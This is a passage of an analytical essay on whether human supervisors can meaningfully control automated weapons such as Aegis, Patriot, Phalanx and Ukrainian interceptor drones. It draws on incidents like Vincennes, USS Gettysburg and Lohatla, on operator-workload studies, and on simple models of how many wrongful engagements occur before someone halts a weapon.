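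The written evidence for the Navy's scepticism is also mixed. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warns sailors that their IFF equipment may be faulty, but the same passage tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. Similar reasoning led to the deaths of the Tornado's crew.

Scharre points out that in the nearly thirty years after an Aegis ship shot down an airliner in 1988, no Aegis ship had done so again. This is good evidence that Aegis crews rarely fire at the wrong thing, but weaker evidence that they can supervise automatic fire. If captains spend months at sea with no rules active, the system couldn't have fired by itself for most of that time. To judge how well crews supervise automatic fire, one would need to know how many hours ships have spent in Auto-Special with the key at green, and how many friendly aircraft came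 within range during those hours.

### Vincennes, 1988

Aegis crews still study a disaster that happened with people in the loop. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, which served both airliners and military aircraft. The airliner's normal route led towards the ship. It was climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian transponder code. The crew took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter, called it on civilian and military frequencies, and got no answer. The captain ordered them to fire, and all 290 people on the airliner died.

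According to Montgomery, the ship's computer records correctly showed a civilian code and a constant climb, but the sailors had wrongly attached a military code to the aircraft's track. Kahn and colleagues add that the crew reported the aircraft as descending. Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that Aegis had "functioned as designed" and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone.

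The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty considered the short time a significant cause, because the gun battle took up most of the captain's attention. Critics of supervision have far shorter windows in mind. The crew had time to call the aircraft repeatedly, but nobody corrected the reports that reached the captain. He also had a reason not to wait, because a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship, USS Stark, with two missiles and killed 37 sailors.

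USS Sides, a frigate 18 nautical miles away with an older radar, correctly identified the airliner. Its captain said twelve years later that the aircraft met none of the criteria for a threat. He thought officers who read only the intelligence warnings, without going on deck to look at the ordinary traffic, could start to see threats that didn't exist. His ship was not the one in a gun battle, but his example suggests that a crew with enough attention to spare could have found the information it needed.

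The accident looks more like a misreading than the bias against the automation that Kahn and colleagues describe. From the details they and Montgomery give, the crew do not seem to have read the system's information correctly and then rejected it.

Scharre argues that more automation might have helped, because a well-written doctrine statement (a preset firing rule) should not have let Aegis fire at an aircraft on a commercial route with a civilian code. That seems right for Iran Air 655, but only if the captain had written a narrow rule beforehand. A captain who feared another attack like the one on the Stark might have written a broad one. The rule would also have needed correct data, which the Vincennes had but a cruiser in the Red Sea in 2024 did not.

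### Gettysburg, 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles, about a minute apart, at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the carrier's group with drones and cruise missiles, and Gettysburg's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. The two airmen in the first jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected before it struck. The second jet accelerated, and the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

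Almost every source that could have shown the jets to be friendly had failed or misled the crew:

- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know that it was not working.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been dropping out for weeks.
- The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots.
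- The radar aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.
- Sailors on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed.

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the crew had tagged the two jets as "unknown". Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence, but it had worked with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

The Navy's investigators still blamed the captain's decision. They found it neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*, and wrote that he had little awareness of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. The Navy relieved him about a month after the shootdown. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes too little joint training and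 a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for sailors speaking up to stop a mistake. Aegis practice leaves the decision to the most experienced person on the ship, which makes sense only if the crew gives that person accurate information and objects when something looks wrong. The captains of both Vincennes and Gettysburg acted on false information from their own teams.

The Gettysburg incident also shows how hard it can be to stop a shot, or prevent the next one, after a mistake. Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." Marine Corps Times quotes investigators' finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. At Dahlgren the crew destroyed a missile in flight within seconds of an order, but doing the same in the Red Sea would have required someone to realize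 that the target was friendly while the missile was still in flight. The crew also had about a minute between the launches to prevent the second one, but did not do so.

Neither TWZ nor Marine Corps Times reports which Aegis setting Gettysburg was using, and the Navy blacked out many of the investigation's conclusions before releasing it. The investigators repeatedly refer to the captain's decision to shoot, which strongly suggests that he approved the engagements. The ship also targeted a third F/A-18 but never fired at it. This also suggests that he controlled the firing, although a crew in Auto-Special could have prevented that shot by turning the key back. If the captain did approve the launches, Gettysburg is another failure with a human in the loop, like Vincennes and probably the Tornado, and provides no direct evidence about supervising automatic fire.

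The incident shows a weakness in the data that automatic fire would rely on. Because IFF and Link 16 were unreliable, a doctrine statement that treated a missing signal as a sign of an enemy could have selected the same two jets, and faster. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem behind the incident existed "across the board", at a time when more than 30 of the Navy's surface warships had taken part in the fighting. The Navy says it has since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

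## What is left of the veto when attacks are very fast or very many?

An Aegis captain facing one or two missiles can usually leave automatic fire off. Crews of the weapons used against missiles that get past Aegis often cannot. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, writes that the Navy's last-ditch guns and short-range missiles exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". Taken literally, this means the collapse claim is true for single shots, but how far that holds depends on the weapon and the incoming threat.

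### Weapons too fast for a veto

Vehicle protection systems leave a supervisor the least time. Trophy and Iron Fist, both Israeli, detect a rocket or missile fired at a tank and destroy it just before it hits, and ARI says they do so in milliseconds. A grenade travelling at 300 metres a second covers 150 metres in half a second. These systems fire before even the quickest supervisor could press a button. The crew can switch the system off, but they are out of the loop for any particular shot.

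In automatic mode, the Phalanx gun's computer does everything from searching for targets to determining whether they are destroyed. The gun's maker, General Dynamics, calls these functions "completely autonomous" in *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024). In manual mode, the computer picks out the threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a training text, mentions an override that lets the operator disengage a target.

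The time available for a veto has to be estimated from range and speed. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* gives the gun a range of a couple of miles and supersonic missiles a speed of half a mile to a mile a second, so such a missile crosses the gun's range in two to four seconds. The website Military Machine, counting from first detection, gives three to four seconds for an engagement with a supersonic missile and six to eight seconds for a slower one. The second figure looks too short to be counted from first detection, because a missile flying at 500 to 600 miles an hour covers only about a mile in that time, and the radar should detect it well before it is that close.

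But General Dynamics lists aircraft, helicopters and small boats as targets for the gun, as well as missiles. A helicopter flying at 150 miles an hour takes 48 seconds to cover two miles, which is enough time to look at it, call it on the radio and stop the gun.

| Weapon and target | Reported or estimated time | Can a supervisor veto a single shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Trophy or Iron Fist against a rocket | Milliseconds to destroy it (ARI) | No |
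| C-RAM against a shell | Seconds from detection to interception (ARI); half a second to override (Singer) | Only by reflex |
| Phalanx against a supersonic missile | 2 to 4 seconds for the missile to cross the gun's range | Only by reflex |
| Mantis against a shell | 4.5 seconds from detection to firing | Hardly ever |
| Goalkeeper against a missile | About 6 seconds from detection to firing | If the mistake is obvious |
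| Phalanx against a helicopter | 48 seconds to cross the gun's range | Yes |

A late veto can still cut a burst short. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second, from a magazine of 1,550. If a supervisor takes 2.25 seconds to react, the average for urgent takeovers in the driving experiments, the gun will have fired about 170 rounds. Stopping it then leaves nearly nine tenths of the magazine unfired, but those 170 rounds may already have destroyed an aircraft.

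### Twenty targets and one supervisor

Ships' crews often choose automatic mode because they face many targets at once. Horowitz, interviewed by Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, says that when too many missiles are coming in, an operator can "basically flip on the algorithm" and let Phalanx pick its own targets. So crews tend to hand over targeting when each supervisor has the most targets to check.

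Suppose *n* targets meet the weapon's criteria within *W* seconds, and a supervisor needs *t* seconds to review each. One supervisor can review at most *W*/*t* of them, and the share reviewed is

share = *W* / (*n* × *t*)

or 100% if the result is larger than that. With 20 targets in 60 seconds and 10 seconds for each, the supervisor reviews 60/10 = 6 targets, or 30%. A weapon in automatic mode engages the other 14 without anyone having looked at them. A weapon that waits for approval lets those 14 through. Reviewing all 20 would take four supervisors who never checked the same track twice.

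Reviewing targets faster may not help much. In the earlier model of the veto, a supervisor with enough time recognised 30% of wrongful engagements. If the supervisor had time to review only a random 30% of targets, the veto would stop 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of wrongful engagements. At three seconds per target, the supervisor could review all 20, but if such short reviews caught only 10% of wrongful engagements, the result would be practically the same.

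Reviewing the most doubtful tracks first would help more. If the wrongful one was always among the six the crew reached, they would again stop 30%. This works when a mistake looks doubtful, as a slow track labelled as a missile might, but not when the software confidently misclassifies a friendly jet.

### How many missiles can one person manage?

The formula assumes that the supervisor goes from one target to the next without a pause. Mary Cummings and her colleagues have used simulated drones and cruise missiles to test how far people fall short of this.

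Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, start from an existing formula for the number of robots one person can manage:

capacity = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to restore it. If a drone can run alone for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one person can manage 120/30 + 1 = 5 drones. This is the review formula in another form, since the operator has 150 seconds to attend to all the drones and spends 30 on each.

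Cummings and Mitchell add the time a drone waits for attention, WT, because the operator is busy with another drone or hasn't noticed the problem:

capacity = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds, capacity falls from five to three. Likewise, if the missile supervisor loses five seconds before each ten-second review, the number of reviews possible in a minute falls from six to four.

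Researchers measured how long drones waited for their operators in a test with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person used one of four versions of the software to supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. In the most automated version, the drones armed and fired by themselves, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action. Across all versions, the biggest cause of delay was operators not noticing that a drone needed them. These delays averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for drones queuing behind one another. Allowing for the delays cut the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise by 36% with the veto and by up to 67% with less automated software.

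Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The experiment also timed how people handled changes of plan and did not measure how often they vetoed a wrong shot. But its operators lost track of what their drones were doing even though they had 30 seconds for each veto, far longer than a gun crew gets.

In a larger experiment, published by Cummings and Guerlain in 2007, 42 US Navy personnel had 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles to redirect in flight to urgent new targets while doing other tasks. With 16 missiles, they did significantly worse on three measures of performance and in situation awareness. The results supported a rule of thumb that performance drops markedly once a person is busy more than 70% of the time.

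In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared earlier simulator studies and found maximums between 1 and 12 vehicles per operator. Operators who did most of the work themselves managed one vehicle, and those who approved the software's proposals typically managed four or five. The figure reached 8 to 12 only with still more automation. Most of the studies relied on expert observers to judge whether operators were coping.

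The higher numbers in the comparison can leave out operators' mistakes. In one of the studies, Dunlap had operators approve attack plans for four, six or eight armed drones, and found that they had got used to accepting proposals that were usually right. With more automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four drones.

These figures don't carry over directly to missile defence. A Tomahawk takes a long time to reach its target, and a drone can circle while its operator thinks. An operator who can redirect 12 cruise missiles in flight could probably vet far fewer than 12 missiles arriving within a minute.

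### One click in Ukraine

Ukraine faces the largest number of attacks. According to Defence24's *Race for the skies*, Russia launched more than 41,500 Shahed-type attack drones in the first seven months of 2026, or nearly 200 a day. The newest have jet engines and fly at up to 600 kilometres an hour. Russia launched nearly 800 of these over four days in late August, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*.

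Ukraine's defences include interceptor drones, cheap aircraft that chase attacking drones and destroy them. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's top commander, credited them with destroying more than 3,500 Russian drones in May, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*. Levytska (2026), in *Technology for autonomous interception of Shahed drones created in Ukraine*, quotes Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, as saying that new technology automates 95% of the interception process and has passed a combat test in Kharkiv Oblast. He also said that an operator selects the target and gives the command to engage, although many reports in June said that some interceptors now shot down Shaheds "autonomously". United24 Media names the maker as MaXon Systems and says the system takes its targets from the country's radar network.

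So the operator of this interceptor is in the loop. The 95% is an official's figure for a weapon his ministry was promoting, and it doesn't show how often the interceptor hits. If the operator can't call the interceptor off once it is on its way, that one click is also the last human decision, even though the interceptor still has to identify its target by itself when it gets close.

The Octopus interceptor may go further. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article from 2026, describes it as designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each intercept. The article gives no source for this and doesn't describe Octopus working that way in combat, so it is evidence only of a design aim. It also says that full autonomy remains rare in Ukraine, with people usually in or on the loop. Ukrainian experts quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* say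 that strike drones and missiles still need an operator.

The Cipher Brief argues that requiring approval for every intercept in a mass drone attack can get people killed, because a supervised weapon could fire within fractions of a second. This is convincing for missiles a few seconds from a ship, but less so for drones that radar has followed for a hundred kilometres. Even a jet-powered drone takes ten minutes to fly that far, and an operator who needs ten seconds for each click could order 60 intercepts in that time. Operators were overwhelmed by having to fly every interceptor by hand, which software can do while a person still approves each intercept.

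Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster, jet-powered drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which are gun crews on the ground, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. These drones are only about three times as fast as the older Shaheds, so speed alone would leave the crews about twenty seconds. The crews presumably also notice them later. Earlier warning could give some of that time back, which is impossible for a tank crew under fire from 150 metres away.

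### What if the target is only a shell?

Supporters of these weapons have a good reply to most of this criticism. Nobody is aboard a mortar shell, so destroying one by mistake wastes some ammunition, while missing one can kill people. ARI exempts defences against such targets from its five-second minimum partly for this reason.

The strength of the reply depends on what else might be in the sky. Let *p* be the chance that a track is harmless, and assume that firing always destroys the target. Firing then costs fewer lives on average if

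*p* × (lives lost by a wrongful engagement) < (1 − *p*) × (lives lost to a missed threat)

Suppose a missed missile would kill 20 people. If the only friendly aircraft nearby are jets with a crew of two, firing is better until the probability *p* that the track is an aircraft reaches 20/22, or 91%. If the track might be an airliner with 200 people aboard, the limit drops to 20/220, or 9%. Trophy reacts to small, fast objects a short distance from a tank, so the expected harm from firing by mistake is nearly always tiny, although the interception can injure people standing close by.

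The reply is nearly decisive for that kind of weapon, but for a gun that also shoots at aircraft, it holds only where friendly and civilian aircraft stay away.

A further problem with ARI's exemption is that, in automatic mode, the software decides whether a track is an incoming munition. ARI uses the Tornado accident to argue for a minimum delay, but the Patriot computer had labelled that aircraft a missile, so the exemption would arguably have covered the shot.

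### When close-in guns hit friends

The best-known cases of an automated defence hitting friendly aircraft are the two Patriot shootdowns in 2003. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues say Patriot's operators had about 15 seconds to veto and count both shootdowns as failed vetoes, although a person probably approved the shot at the Tornado. Accidents involving Phalanx are less well known, and the supervisor's role differed in each.

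In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a target for gunnery practice. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that the officer in charge of the gun had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still in range.

In October 1989 the gun on the American ship El Paso hit a practice drone, then fired again as the wreckage fell towards the sea. Some of the rounds struck another American ship, Iwo Jima, and killed an officer. The crew had only the moments between the first burst and the mistaken second one to notice that the gun was still targeting the drone.

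During an Iraqi missile attack in February 1991, the battleship Missouri released chaff, clouds of metallic strips that confuse radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri. As with the F/A-18 in 2003, asking whether the target was friendly would not have helped, because the danger was to something friendly behind it.

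## What does a supervisor control besides the single shot?

When a weapon fires too fast for anyone to veto a shot, the person at the console can still stop it from firing again. The crew can also block its launchers, take it out of automatic mode, or change its rules after something has gone wrong. Defenders of supervised weapons base their case on these powers because none of them requires judging a particular target within seconds.

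In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) says that people keep control of an autonomous system by predicting how it will behave, so that they use it only where it works, and by correcting it when it fails. If nobody can intervene once the weapon is operating, they can rely only on their prediction until it has finished. A supervisor can also correct the weapon. Scharre regards the supervisor as a fail-safe who can limit the damage, even one who learns of a failure only from the first wrongful engagement.

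Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before someone corrects it. It grows with the warhead's power, the time people need to step in, the speed of engagements, the amount of ammunition and the area the weapon can reach.

### Counting the shots before a halt

Suppose a weapon starts to pick wrong targets, makes *r* engagements a minute, and people need *D* minutes to notice and stop it. The number of wrongful engagements is then about

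1 + *r* × *D*

where the 1 is the engagement that begins the failure. At two engagements a minute and five minutes to stop, that makes 1 + 2 × 5 = 11. If nobody can reach the weapon, it fires until its ammunition runs out. The table shows some cases for a weapon carrying 20 missiles.

| Engagements a minute (*r*) | Minutes to notice and stop (*D*) | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
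| 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 (no ammunition left) |
| 20 | 0.5 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 (no ammunition left) |
| 2 or 20 | nobody can stop it | 20 |

A person who needs half a minute to react can't veto a shot at a missile that is three seconds away. But if the weapon is limited to two engagements a minute, the same person can stop a failure after two wrongful engagements instead of 20. This is the best argument against the collapse claim, because it shows that a supervisor can make a large difference even with no time to override any single shot.

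Supervision no longer differs from having no human in control when the halt comes too late to prevent any engagement. With *M* missiles aboard, this happens once *D* reaches (*M* − 1) / *r*. For the weapon in the table, that is nine and a half minutes at two engagements a minute and 57 seconds at twenty.

The formula assumes that every engagement during the failure is wrongful and that targets never run out, but neither is likely. In 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg fired about one missile a minute at friendly jets, and nobody on watch ordered a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The formula would give about six wrongful engagements, but the ship fired two missiles, partly because few jets were in the air. A failure may also affect only some targets. If one engagement in ten is wrongful, the earlier example falls from 11 to 1 + 0.1 × 2 × 5 = 2. But a crew watching mostly correct engagements would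 probably take longer than five minutes to notice the failure.

A halted weapon can't defend anyone, so a crew that suspects an error during an attack may reasonably let the weapon keep firing.

### Blocking the weapon and choosing its mode

An Aegis crew can block every launch with the Fire Inhibit Switch, including launches the computer would make automatically under its doctrine statements. Scharre thinks it matters that the crews of today's supervised defences are on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. Their commands travel by wire, and if the software fails to respond, they can disable the machine by hand. A remote supervisor would depend on a radio link and on software, and an enemy who hacked the weapon might also block the command to stop it.

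Designers must therefore decide what a remotely supervised weapon does when its link breaks. Scharre describes three choices for uncrewed vehicles. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved and doesn't use lethal force even to defend itself. A "fail-dangerous" vehicle may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. A "fail-deadly" vehicle keeps looking for new targets and attacking them. Jamming would cut off the supervisor of a fail-deadly weapon, so the weapon is supervised only while the link works.

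By choosing when to use automatic mode, a supervisor limits how often the weapon can make an automatic mistake. Suppose a ship patrols for 720 hours in a month and uses automatic mode only during two hours of attack. If false tracks appear at random, this removes 99.7% of the chances for an automatic wrongful engagement. In the earlier model, a veto with a five-second window stopped only 11% of wrongful engagements. The true benefit is smaller than 99.7%, because friendly aircraft and radar interference are probably more common during an attack. Crews can also make mistakes when the weapon is not in automatic mode, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

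The American C-RAM shows how a crew can combine such limits. According to Scharre, its software marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft, and an operator then checks each target and authorises the gun to fire, which puts the operator in the loop. The half-second override that Singer describes would put the operator on the loop, so either the gun has been used both ways or one account is wrong. In Scharre's account, the software prevents the kind of mistake that people are slow to notice, and the operator watches for anything the designers didn't foresee.

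### Changing the rules after the Tornado

Scharre credits people with preventing many more Patriot shootdowns after the two in 2003. He considers what might have happened if nobody could have observed or halted the system. The cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was so unusual that it probably would not have recurred. But the misidentification of the Tornado could well have happened again, and Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

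A Patriot shot down the Tornado on the fourth day of a 30-day campaign. If a fully autonomous Patriot had made the same mistake every four days, it would have shot down six or seven more aircraft in the remaining 26 days. This estimate is crude because a single event can't establish a rate. The true figure could have been zero or several times higher.

After the Tornado was lost, the launchers were put on standby. The order to bring them back to ready led to the loss of the F/A-18, ten days after the Tornado. The formula counts wrongful engagements from one failure until one halt, but the F/A-18 was lost to a different failure. The first correction had not removed that failure and contributed to the loss.

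Putting the launchers on standby also did not change how the software classified aircraft. Shortly after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the radar. Standby may be why no Patriot missile was launched, although a radar lock alone does not mean one would have been.

The Patriot shootdowns stopped only when the Air Force withdrew the crews' authority to fire. So the 2003 record supports Scharre's argument, but not as it applies to supervisors. Scharre writes that the battery that shot down the Tornado needed a person's approval to fire, which puts its crew in the loop rather than on it. Commanders limited the damage by changing the rules hours or days later. They could have done the same with an unsupervised weapon by no longer using it.

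### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers during a training exercise at Lohatla. The first press account, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), made the weapon sound out of control. It reported that the "wildly swinging computerised" gun sprayed hundreds of shells around the firing position and emptied its magazines while an officer risked her life trying to stop it.

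The official account was different. In *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007), the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, told parliament that eight twin-barrelled guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, firing at targets on the ground. All were set to manual, meaning the crews aimed them and clamped the barrels. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, technicians repaired it, and when it resumed firing it swung fully to the left. One barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds "in under a second" along the row of crews. Besides the nine dead, 15 soldiers were injured.

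Reports differ on how long the burst lasted. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) put it at one-eighth of a second, which would require firing 7,200 to 9,600 rounds a minute from one barrel, faster than a Phalanx. At the 550 rounds a minute usually quoted for each barrel of this type of gun, the burst would have taken about two seconds. Either way, nobody beside the gun had time to intervene.

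Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that an army board of inquiry blamed a broken part between the lever that selects the hand drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Engelbrecht (2008), in *Software acquitted*, reported that the board and the police had ruled out both a software fault and negligence. The gun had not selected a target, so this was not an automatic engagement and can't show how well people supervise one.

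The accident tests the damage-limiting argument because the crews were next to the weapon, as Scharre wants supervisors to be. Physical access is useless when a burst ends before anyone can move. If the first press account was right and the gun kept firing, access was useless because nobody could safely approach it.

The army's later response did more to limit the damage. According to Semono, investigators found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type, so more accidents were quite possible. The army withdrew the guns. The board recommended a redesign and learned that a pin had failed on such a gun in another country, and that the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The delay that mattered most at Lohatla was in getting this information to the people using the gun, and a supervisor at the console could not have shortened it.

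### The person who launches a Harpy also chooses

People who launch unsupervised munitions such as the Israeli Harpy also have the powers described so far. They choose when to use the weapon, where to send it and what kind of target it should attack. If the first one hits the wrong radar, they can refuse to launch a second. If these powers count as control when a supervisor has them, they should also count when nobody can stop the weapon.

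Scharre's comparison of two anti-radar weapons shows how much choices made before launch can limit the damage from a targeting error. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes and has to be launched at a known or likely radar, so the person who fires it can consider that radar and whatever is near it. The Harpy can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, and its operators need to know only roughly where enemy radars might be. Nobody can steer either weapon after launch, but a targeting error by the HARM is likely to do less damage because the missile has less time and space to find a wrong target.

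On the formula above, the Harpy compares well with a supervised weapon. It carries one warhead, so a faulty Harpy can make at most one wrongful engagement, while the supervised weapon with 20 missiles made 11. The risk increases if its operators launch 20 Harpies before learning what the first one hit. Because identical weapons tend to share flaws, Scharre wants armed forces to add up the damage potential of all weapons of one type operating at once.

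Defenders can reply that a supervisor still has power after the weapon is switched on. While a Harpy searches for two and a half hours, a ceasefire may begin or a friendly unit may arrive with its own radar. The Harpy's operators may hear about this but be unable to act because, as Scharre notes, they may not be able to recall it in flight. The supervisor of a similar weapon with a working link could call off the attack.

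The value of a supervisor's continuing power to intervene depends mainly on how long the weapon operates. Far more new information can arrive while a drone patrols for a day than during a four-minute missile flight. Scharre thinks a fully autonomous patrol drone would be especially dangerous in a crisis. Commanders launch a Harpy only to attack, but they might send a reusable armed drone on patrol before any fighting has started, which would let the machine determine whether a war begins.

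### What if nobody notices the error?

A supervisor can only halt a failure that someone has detected. Let *d* be the chance that anyone detects it before the ammunition runs out. The expected number of wrongful engagements is then

*d* × (1 + *r* × *D*) + (1 − *d*) × *M*

For the weapon with 20 missiles, two engagements a minute and five minutes to stop it, this gives:

- 11.9 if the chance of detection is 90%
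- 15.5 if it is 50%
- 19.1 if it is 10%

An unsupervised weapon would make 20. With poor detection, the supervisor can halt the weapon but almost never has a reason to do so.

Past accidents suggest that detection is often slow. Scharre describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the first chain of failures took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. The crew of Apollo 13 and their ground controllers took 17 minutes to find out why their instruments were giving strange readings, though the crew had heard the explosion.

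A weapon crew has an easier job than reactor operators in one respect, because it can stop a missile battery without knowing what is wrong with it. A reactor goes on producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators must find the fault. But the crew must first suspect that something is wrong, and Scharre points out that Patriot cannot detect that it has shot down a friendly aircraft. The crew has to learn this from outside, such as from a pilot on the radio or an airfield waiting for a jet that doesn't return. A supervisor without such a connection is in nearly the same position as the operator of a Harpy.

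Scharre also argues for keeping people involved because they make different mistakes from one another. A software flaw affects every copy of a weapon, while thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same error. This argument is weaker when one organisation has trained them all. The Army had taught every Patriot crew to trust the same software, so its crews were likely to miss the same errors.

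### Control exercised before the launch

Wood (2026) goes further than the objection about the Harpy. He argues that people can have meaningful control of a weapon entirely through what they do beforehand, even if nobody watches it in operation. He adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that only the policy loop needs a person.

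Wood describes an anti-tank weapon that senses radar reflections, engine noise and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from fields and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers have gone home but tanks are still operating. The commander can also limit its range, set it to switch itself off after an hour, and make it fire only if several sensors agree. Wood compares this to a thermostat, which lets its owner control the heating without deciding each time it comes on.

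Wood worries more about some systems that keep a person in the loop than about unsupervised weapons. Software that recommends targets may lead people to defer to it and approve attacks without thinking about them. He calls such systems "will-offloading". Someone who plans an attack with an unsupervised weapon has to think through the whole engagement in advance, and Wood calls a weapon used this way "will-extending".

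Wood's standard for control is very easy to meet. He says that a person who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control of the gun and is using it with gross negligence. He accepts that, by this standard, a careful commander and a reckless one both have control, so distinguishing them requires other standards, such as the law's demand for precautions. He also assumes that commanders act in good faith and know their weapon's limits, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field.

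Prior command fails when its information is wrong, and an episode from the Kosovo war that Scharre quotes shows what live control can add. In April 1999 the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where a Serbian radar was supposed to be. The weapons officer steered it using a camera in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The planners had chosen a single target at a single place, a narrower limit than most of those Wood suggests, but it would still have led an unsupervised weapon to a church. The officer was able to respond in nine seconds because he had a picture of the target, which a radar operator seldom has.

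In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders deliberate before the weapon is in use. Her "advance control directive" is based on advance care directives, in which patients record what treatment they want in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders and experts would work through the weapon's likely decisions in a simulation, which would be slowed down for a fast weapon and speeded up for one that drifts under the sea for weeks. They would then authorise a set of actions and accept responsibility for them.

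This addresses the complaint that a few seconds leave no room for deliberation. The medical parallel is limited, though, because a patient who recovers can make the decisions again, whereas the person who launched an unsupervised weapon can decide the whole time but has no way of communicating a decision to the weapon.

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, also prefer command to control. They think that "meaningful human control" suits machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. Their model is mission command, in which leaders state their intent and the limits, and leave subordinates to work out how to achieve it. But the description of mission command they cite includes monitoring the situation and assessing progress. A commander who can't see or reach a weapon after launch is missing part of what mission command requires, so the model fits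 a supervised weapon better than an unsupervised one.

A rule written beforehand can even limit damage in place of the supervisor. After share prices crashed within minutes in 2010, American regulators expanded the use of "circuit breakers", which halt trading automatically when a price falls too quickly, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. A weapon could likewise stop after two engagements until someone switched it on again. A failure could then cause no more than two wrongful engagements, however long people took to notice, whereas the supervised weapon made 11. But against twelve incoming missiles, the weapon would also stop after the second unless someone was there to restart it.

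### Does weak supervision lower the standard?

Bode and Watts object to accepting these arguments because of the effect on later weapons. They argue that armed forces set standards through what they do as well as what they declare, and that this is how weak supervision of air defences came to seem normal. If a person who can do almost nothing about a shot counts as controlling a Phalanx, the developer of the next weapon can claim that its supervisor is in control too.

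Future weapons may lack the features that make supervision useful in today's defences. Scharre lists three: today's systems protect places or vehicles with people in them, they fire at objects and not at people, and their operators can physically disable them. A drone hunting over a city, supervised by someone hundreds of kilometres away, would lack all three, and its maker could still truthfully say that it had a human on the loop.

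Patriot's history gives Bode and Watts some support, since the Army went from advising against automatic mode to making it the default. But the Army also tightened human control after the accidents of 2003 by adding the consent requirement of Weapon Safe, and Scharre thinks the same accidents explain why the C-RAM combines automatic safeguards with human approval. The Navy has used much the same automation as Patriot for decades without making automatic fire its normal practice. So habit can weaken human control, but the American services have not all moved in the same direction, and a bad accident can reverse the trend.

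Armed forces could reduce the risk by saying what a weapon's supervisor can do, not only that the weapon has one. They could state how many wrongful engagements the weapon could make before it was stopped, how its crew would learn of an error, and what the weapon does if its communications link breaks. The answers would be very different for a Phalanx crew and the distant supervisor of a hunting drone, even though both are on the loop.

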